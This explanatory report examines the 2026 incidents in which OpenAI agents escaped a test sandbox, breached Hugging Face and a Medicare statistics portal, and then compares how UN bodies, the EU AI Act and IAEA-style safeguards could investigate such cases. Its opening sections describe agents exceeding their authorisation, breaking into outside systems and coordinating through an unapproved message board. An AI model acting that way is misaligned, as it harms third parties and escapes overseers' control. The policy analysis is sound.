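In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a restricted part of an Australian government website. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to break into either. The incidents are a good test of how much an international body can find out when humans lose control of an AI system, even briefly. The UN found out very little for itself. Its account of the Hugging Face breach relies mainly on what the two companies disclosed and on a brief outside investigation, and Australia's prime minister first made the Australian breach public.

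### Who knew, and when

The Hugging Face breach began with OpenAI's tests of how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, with some help from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

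OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. Its models were already escaping their sandbox in late May, and the company let the evaluation run, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's employees didn't know the agents had reached Hugging Face until several days later, according to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). OpenAI then detected the behaviour and investigated. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An outside body that relied on the company's first explanation would have missed this misalignment, which matters most for human control.

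The Australian breach began when OpenAI assigned a model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The model struggled to find the published figures, then got into non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and saved its own files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, Compton reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026).

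Most of the Australian dates come from a press conference Anthony Albanese gave in New York (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds two more from the Guardian's reporting.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who supplied the date |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI sees models escaping their sandbox | OpenAI |
| 18 June | A model enters the Medicare portal | Albanese |
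| July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the Medicare breach while reviewing past activity | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report on Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal | Albanese |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | The Guardian |
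| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cyber security centre | Albanese |
| About 18 September | The responsible minister hears | Albanese |
| 19–20 September | Albanese hears | Albanese |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | The Guardian |
| 23 September (24 September in Australia) | Albanese tells the public | Albanese |

The email reached Australia 84 days after the breach. For about the first 58 days, nobody seems to have known about the breach, including OpenAI. For the remaining 26 or so, OpenAI knew and was still investigating. It has since said it should have shared its early findings sooner. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period. If OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours of discovery, Australia would still have found out about 59 days after the breach. Shortening the first period would have required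 watching the agents more closely while they worked.

A deadline of this kind would also be hard to verify. The mid-August date comes only from OpenAI, and a company that missed the deadline could claim to have discovered a breach later than it did. An inspector would need the company's internal messages and logs to disprove the claim.

Personal contact with executives didn't help either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at a meeting of innovation ministers from the G20, which includes Australia, in North Carolina on 2 September, according to a caption in Singh's *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026). OpenAI had known about the breach for about two weeks by then. Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, also met Altman in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it at the time.

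### What the public accounts rest on

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the agents had coordinated a several-day hack through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. An outside investigation like this is much stronger evidence than a company's own report. But METR has no legal right to a company's records, so it presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

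Australia has its own evidence because the model left files on a government server. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, is helping with a forensic investigation. That investigation could show what the model did on the server, but not what instructions OpenAI gave it or when OpenAI found out.

National authorities have ways to get that information. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the Hugging Face breach by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. California's attorney general has served a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. The Australian government set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary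 committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The EU has its own rules for AI models, though Constantin notes that they may not cover the unreleased model.

There may well be other incidents that no government knows about. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during tests, and that agents under test read confidential files at Indian companies. Nobody outside the developers can say what share of all such incidents these cases represent.

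### The UN's Panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325. The Panel has 40 experts from every region, who serve in a personal capacity and independently of governments and companies (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The Dialogue is a forum where governments meet companies, researchers and campaigners.

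Neither can demand information, inspect a laboratory, or rule that a state or company has broken a commitment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" to record where scientists agree and disagree. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The General Assembly could hardly have given the Panel stronger powers over companies, since its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations.

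The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can move quickly, however. It published a brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI's own report. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research, according to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. In the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions that could lead to loss of control were all present in this case: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The experts gave no probability of a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping these agents does not show that humans could stop more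 capable ones.

The brief also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a good argument for pooling reports internationally, as the Panel's own position shows. Two days after the brief came out, Albanese announced that another OpenAI agent had got into a government system a month before the Hugging Face breach, an incident that nobody had a duty to report to the Panel.

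In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel treats the breach mainly as a fault in the models and neglects the company's failure to supervise them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that talk of "rogue" agents could help OpenAI defend itself, and Singh thinks it obscures the company's responsibility. The criticism of the Panel is a little unfair, because the Panel said plainly in its press release that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked". But the critics have identified a real gap. Somebody at OpenAI presumably knew in late May that models were escaping, and somebody let the tests continue. To learn who they were and what they knew, an investigator would have to read internal emails and question managers. METR investigated the agents, and the Panel had no means of going further.

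The Global Dialogue is even less suited to finding things out. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Recurring themes, according to the two co-chairs, included unequal access to AI, the protection of children and the need for more technical capacity in developing countries. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. The delegates met 18 days after the Medicare breach, but none of them could have raised it because OpenAI itself did not discover it until about five weeks after the meeting.

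The Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The Panel has three years.

### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council is the only UN body that could order inspections against a government's wishes, as it did in Iraq, but the United States and China can each veto such an order. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has studied technical ways to verify limits on AI, but the Council has no AI inspectors who could use them.

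On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, justified the meeting by saying that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

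The Council heard from Bengio, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and that Altman asked for rapid, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents and common standards for measuring frontier AI's capabilities and risks. Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach the same day.

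Amodei also proposed common standards for testing AI for misuse and loss of control. He wanted governments to notify each other of incidents "significant to global security", and to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In Xinhua's account, he was the only one of the three to ask for verification, through systems that would let states assess frontier AI and check that others were keeping their commitments.

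Which events such a system picks up will depend on how an incident is defined. The Medicare model apparently reached no personal records, and the portal holds fairly mundane statistics, so Amodei's test would probably exclude the case. A rule covering any unauthorised access to a government system would include it. The broader rule would produce many more reports, most of them minor, but a pattern would probably appear first in minor incidents.

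Delangue made the most demanding request for evidence, suggesting that companies should have to share full agent traces, which are records of what an agent did at each step. Investigators could use these traces to check a company's account. But the trace of a successful hack could also help the next attacker, and might reveal how a company trains and tests its models. It would be safer to give complete traces to a small group of investigators and publish an edited version after the victims have fixed the weaknesses.

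None of this can go far without the United States and China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At the Geneva Dialogue, the American delegate stressed AI adoption, economic growth and using AI in a way that preserves liberty.

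American domestic policy is similar. Tanner and colleagues explain that an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but disclaims any mandatory licensing. The US government is unlikely to require developers to give UN inspectors access that it does not require for itself.

China took the opposite position in the Council, according to the Center on International Cooperation. China's main plan for a new institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries had signed the founding agreement by the end of a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the organisation will probably be based there. Chinese officials present it as a platform for deeper cooperation between countries on innovation. Such a platform doesn't need inspectors, so China's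 support for it is little evidence of whether China would let foreigners examine its laboratories. Tanner and colleagues see the organisation as part of an ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

### The US-China incident channel

After a summit in Washington between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. However, the summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

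China's one-page statement on the summit had few details. The announced terms do not specify what counts as an incident, how soon one side must call the other, who will answer, or whether the caller must supply evidence. As of early December, it is unclear whether the November dialogue took place.

The channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped with either of the 2026 breaches, because one involved two American companies and the other an American company and Australia. It could be valuable in a more dangerous case, such as an agent from an American laboratory getting into the computers of a Chinese electricity company. If American officials called to explain that this was an accident, Chinese officials would have some reason not to assume an attack. But an attacker would say the same thing, so Chinese officials would also want the agent's trace and its developer's instructions,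 with some proof that nobody had altered them. The channel, as announced, provides only for the call and not for sharing this evidence.

The call also depends on Washington knowing about the incident. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare breach, and the announced terms don't require a company to tell its own government promptly. To be useful, the channel would need rules requiring developers on both sides to report incidents promptly to their governments.

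### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. None of them is worded as a claim that can be checked, though some could be reworded as one fairly easily.

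The closest principle is that independent experts "can check developers are managing those risks". An inspector could ask each developer which experts it had admitted, when they came and what they saw. But a developer could claim to comply after letting one sympathetic expert spend an afternoon reading its public documents. Singh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have already made a more precise promise, to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. An inspector could test this by comparing an evaluator's computer permissions with an employee's.

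Under another guardrail, developers should be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". OpenAI might argue that 26 days was quick for a complete account of the Medicare breach, while Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long". A deadline in hours would settle what counts as quick, if the compact also defined an incident and gave somebody the right to check when it was discovered. Openness is harder to verify, because an inspector cannot tell what a company has left out without seeing what it knows.

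The guardrail on control combines three claims: AI does what we want, we can tell when it is going wrong, and we can step in. Inspectors could test the third with a shutdown drill, but the incidents show why the other two need separate tests. In late May, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong but let the evaluation run. In June, it apparently did not know that its model had entered a government server. "What we want" is too vague to test, and "we" could mean the developer, its customers or the public.

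The remaining guardrail is that the public can be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm", and that AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. A survey could measure public confidence, but that confidence may not match how safe a system is. The promise about bad actors has no exceptions, so a single criminal with access to a chatbot would break it.

It is early to judge the compact by its wording. Burnham needs the support of G20 members, including the United States and China, so it makes sense to begin with phrases that few governments would reject. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could supply the missing definitions and deadlines. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to work with it on independent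 evaluations, but its inspectors would still need the companies' permission to enter.

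## The European Commission's power to inspect AI models

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can order a company to hand over evidence about an AI model and fine it for refusing. No UN body can do this. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the new powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

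The EU can give the Commission this power because its 27 member states gave up some control long before the AI Act. They accept that EU regulations bind companies directly and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what those regulations mean. They also share a single market, and the EU used its power to regulate that market as the legal basis for the AI Act. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, so no government can protect a domestic company by not investigating it. A developer in California must also comply to sell its models in the EU.

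A global body could copy the Act's wording, but it would have no market from which to exclude developers and no court that every government already obeys. Its members would have to agree to ban a developer's products whenever the inspectors told them to, and the United States and China would have to decide whether to give foreigners that power over their own companies. Willing countries could make such an agreement among themselves, and it might work if together they bought enough AI. But however large their market, the threat of a ban would not give inspectors leverage over a model that an army builds for its own use.

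### How "safety" becomes a document

The Act is meant to ensure a "high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". Nobody could inspect a company for compliance with that phrase, so the EU has narrowed it in several steps.

The strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which are so capable or so widely used that they could do harm on a large scale. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks from its development, release or use. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

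The Code of Practice adds detail to the vague phrase "assess and reduce". Signing the Code is voluntary, and the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the relevant measures. A signatory may keep developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also write a Model Report that describes, among other things, how it has used the model and how it plans to develop it over the next six months. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

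The Commission can request this paperwork, which turns "safety" into a claim that officials can check: "Before releasing model C, the company judged its systemic risks acceptable, on the basis of the tests in this report." An official can confirm that the report exists, predates the release, and covers the risks that concern the Commission, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Confirming that the judgement was right is much harder, because the company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk and its own staff usually choose the tests. To assess the risks independently, the Commission needs access to the model.

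### Documents, tests, bans and fines

The Commission will usually begin with a request for information. Under Article 91, it can ask developers for the documents that the Act requires them to keep, and for any other information it needs to assess their compliance. It must give its reasons and a deadline. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the model is safe. A company's answers therefore deserve more trust than its reports under the Hiroshima code, where the worst penalty for a false statement is removal from a web page.

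If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, carries out the evaluation. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the office a formal alert.

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, allows it to demand a model's weights, its source code, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Evaluators can have every level of access that the company's own employees have. This matters because the public version's answers have passed through the company's safeguards. An evaluator with the weights can remove those safeguards and find out what a thief could do with the model.

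The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Suppose the evaluators use 500 secret questions to test whether a model will help build a weapon. If the company could read the questions, it could train the next version to refuse those 500 and little else.

The evaluators can be AI Office staff or outside experts. The Commission can recruit experts through an open call or a public tender, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably sensible, because many of the people who understand these models best have worked with their developers. The company can object to an expert, but the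 Commission decides.

Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission search offices without warning or question employees, both of which EU competition officials can do. To find out who at OpenAI let the tests continue after models began escaping, the Commission would have to make a written request for emails and rely on the company to search for them honestly.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. If the developer offers its own remedies instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer broke the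 rules.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

For a large developer, losing access to the EU market would cost far more than the fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If a quarter of its sales were in the EU and depended on one model, a year-long ban on that model would cost it €5 billion in revenue. A ban would also harm European businesses that had built products on the model, because they would suddenly lose access to it. Companies know that this makes the Commission less likely to impose one.

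### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's new powers were first tested almost immediately. By the start of August, it was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). One case was the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model got into three organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews.

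Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These are good questions because the Commission can check most of the answers against records. If a developer claims to follow its evaluators' advice, the Commission can ask to see that advice and the date of each change made in response.

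On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. They had not begun by 6 December. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

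The Commission can already demand documents and evaluate models without opening a formal investigation. Opening one would mainly start the process that leads to a fine. The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for breaches before 2 August, although the duties already applied then.

### Does the Act cover tests inside a laboratory?

The companies' more serious defence is that the Act may not apply to these tests. It exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. Mishcon de Reya also quotes an exemption for "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. On this reading, the EU's rules did not yet apply to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face hack. The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and developers must be able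 to build dangerous prototypes to learn how to make them safe.

The contrary reading starts from Article 55, which requires developers to deal with risks from a model's "development" as well as its release. That word would have little effect if the duty began only at release. Pistillo points out that a developer can have duties before releasing a model that the Act will later cover, and the Code of Practice applies them to the model's "entire lifecycle". The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

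The Commission has two further arguments. First, the exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real-world setting. OpenAI can reply that it designed the test for a sandbox and that the escape was an accident. Second, the Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. An exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. But the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union", which might exclude a test that American staff ran on American computers.

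The companies probably have the better argument about models they never release, because "any" testing is hard to read narrowly. The Commission's case is stronger for models that were already on sale. For example, if OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU by July, it had a duty to assess the model's risks, and officials can ask whether it considered that the model might help with a break-in. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

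If the companies are right, the Commission can inspect a model only after developers have finished testing it with its safeguards off. Pistillo notes that California avoided this dispute by explicitly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The EU could amend the Act to do the same.

### Capacity, independence and objections

The AI Office needs skilled people to use its legal powers, but only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and they have to supervise several of the world's richest companies. Outside experts partly make up for this shortage. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford is the office's lead scientific adviser. The office has also set up a secure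 channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel may prove more useful than it looks, because evaluating a model cannot uncover an incident that the company has kept secret.

Independence is a weaker point. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but the AI Office is legally part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States. A company can challenge a fine in court, but if the Commission quietly dropped a case to get a better deal on tariffs, a judge might never review that decision.

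Some companies object to the rules themselves. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission replied that companies outside the Code would have to prove compliance in other ways and might face closer scrutiny. Others wanted to delay the Act. In September 2025, Virkkunen opposed a delay, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU conceded that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected". The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time.

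The US government's objection is broader. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued there that the Act spares companies from following 27 different national laws, and promised to cut red tape. The Act applies to European and foreign developers on the same terms, but most leading developers outside China are American, as are both companies the Commission is now preparing to investigate.

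## Nuclear safeguards and nuclear test monitoring

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors into countries that have no common market or court. Its main authority comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and agreed to let the agency check all their nuclear material. The agency calls these checks safeguards. In 2024, it applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had accepted the comprehensive version.

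"Peaceful use" of nuclear technology is about as vague as most AI principles. Negotiators made it checkable by tying it to two metals, uranium and plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that a nuclear bomb needs one or the other, and that making them pure enough is harder than designing the bomb. Both metals are fairly rare and emit radiation, so instruments can find them. An inspector can therefore test a claim like "all the plutonium that this state declared is still in this building".

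### Counting uranium and plutonium

A state must first declare to the IAEA nearly every facility that holds nuclear material, supply the floor plans, and send regular accounts of the material there. Inspectors compare the plans with the building during and after construction, so that nobody can add a room or pipe unnoticed. They then compare the accounts with what they count, weigh and measure.

Inspectors can't measure everything precisely. Suppose a store holds 400 cans of plutonium and the operator has secretly removed 8 kg. If the operator emptied a few cans, inspectors can find out by quickly weighing all 400. If the operator took 200 grams from each of 40 cans, a rough weighing might miss it, so inspectors also measure a random sample more precisely. Sampling 22 cans gives them a 91% chance of picking at least one of the 40. For the most sensitive materials, the IAEA aims for a 90–95%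 chance of detection.

Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals. If a container's seal is intact and the camera recorded nobody near it, the earlier measurement of its contents still holds. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to measure the material again and may not be able to tell where it has been.

The IAEA also had to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors must notice the loss. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount a state would need to make one bomb. The timeliness goal is the longest that a diversion of that amount should go undetected, which depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

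| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three if it is still in used reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three if it is still in used reactor fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Twelve months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | Twelve months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and enrichment increases its share. Critics quoted by Baker think that a bomb could need only an eighth to a half of these amounts, and that modern enrichment plants work too fast for the deadlines. Even if they are right, two inspectors who use the same figures will agree on whether a facility has met them.

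The central calculation is the material balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plutonium store starts the year with 400 kg, receives 120 kg and ships out 90 kg. It should have 430 kg left, but inspectors measure 427 kg. The missing 3 kg is less than a significant quantity (8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb), but it could still be theft. If the measurement error for the whole balance has a standard deviation of 1 kg, an honest operator would show a shortfall this large only about once in 700 balances, so the inspectors should ask for an explanation. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, an error of 0.5% comes to 40 kg, enough for five bombs. Measurements alone can't rule out theft at such a plant, which is one reason the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and surprise visits.

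The IAEA draws conclusions about states once a year. The most favorable, called the broader conclusion, is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, including any that inspectors might not have known about. For 2025, the agency reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the EU's statement to the agency's board in June 2026. It draws no conclusion for some states with little nuclear material because they have kept an outdated agreement that limits its checks. An AI body could likewise report the cases it cannot judge as a separate category.

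If the IAEA finds a discrepancy, it asks the state to explain, repeats its measurements, or requests a special inspection. It can then take the case to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, and from there to the UN Security Council. Under its rules, the agency can do this when it is unable to verify that no nuclear material is missing, even if it can't prove that the state is building a bomb. The agency's own penalties are weak, mainly the loss of technical help and of membership privileges. Harsher penalties are up to governments, and any of the five permanent members of the Council can veto them.

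### Iraq and North Korea

According to Baker, no state in about 50 years is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. States that wanted to cheat built secret facilities instead. Comprehensive safeguards did not reveal those in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria.

Iraq, which came closest to a bomb, ran part of its secret programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The world learned the programme's extent only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. Governments had designed the inspection system to check declared sites, so the inspectors had not been careless in missing this work. The negotiators had apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would report any secret plants, that most states would find them too difficult to build, and that no government would accept inspectors roaming its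 country.

The IAEA then discovered that it already had some useful powers it had never used, including the right to take environmental samples. Inspectors wipe a cloth over a surface and send it to a laboratory, which can detect tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The agency needed a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, to gain broader powers. States that accept it must also declare activities such as making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit the sites of these activities at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country. A state that cannot allow a visit must try to answer the agency's questions another way.

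Each state has to accept the protocol separately, and by the end of 2024 only 137 of the 182 with comprehensive safeguards had done so. The changes that the IAEA's members could adopt by majority vote took effect years sooner. The founders of an AI inspectorate should probably give it broad power to change its own methods, since they are unlikely to foresee every way to cheat.

No state is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the Additional Protocol applied to it. This may mean that the protocol deters cheating, or that few of the states that wanted to cheat accepted it. Even with the protocol, the IAEA relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

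Inspectors were more successful in North Korea. After it accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, and only a small amount. Some plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate, so chemists can estimate when a sample was last purified. The inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years, and so had produced more than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993.

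The Council urged North Korea to cooperate. After a decade of negotiations, North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the false declaration within months, but this did not change the outcome. They were able to detect it because North Korea had to declare specific details that chemists could contradict, rather than just make a general promise of peaceful use.

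### Iran, and what inspectors can see now

Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally for several years. Inspectors asked to take samples at three undeclared places, partly because of tips from other governments, and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and the agency has not been able to check Iran's centrifuge workshops since. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June.

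The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In September 2025 it agreed on new procedures with Iran, and by November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed another resolution against the country. When American and Israeli attacks resumed in February 2026, all inspections stopped again. Since then inspectors have returned only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, most recently on 12–15 September, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

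Bushehr is the least worrying site because its fuel is only 4.5% uranium-235, while weapons use about 90%. Just before the war, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but they have not seen it for almost 18 months, and the agency cannot say where it is. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

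Satellite images are a poor substitute. Commercial images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but an analyst can't tell from the images whether the vehicles were moving it.

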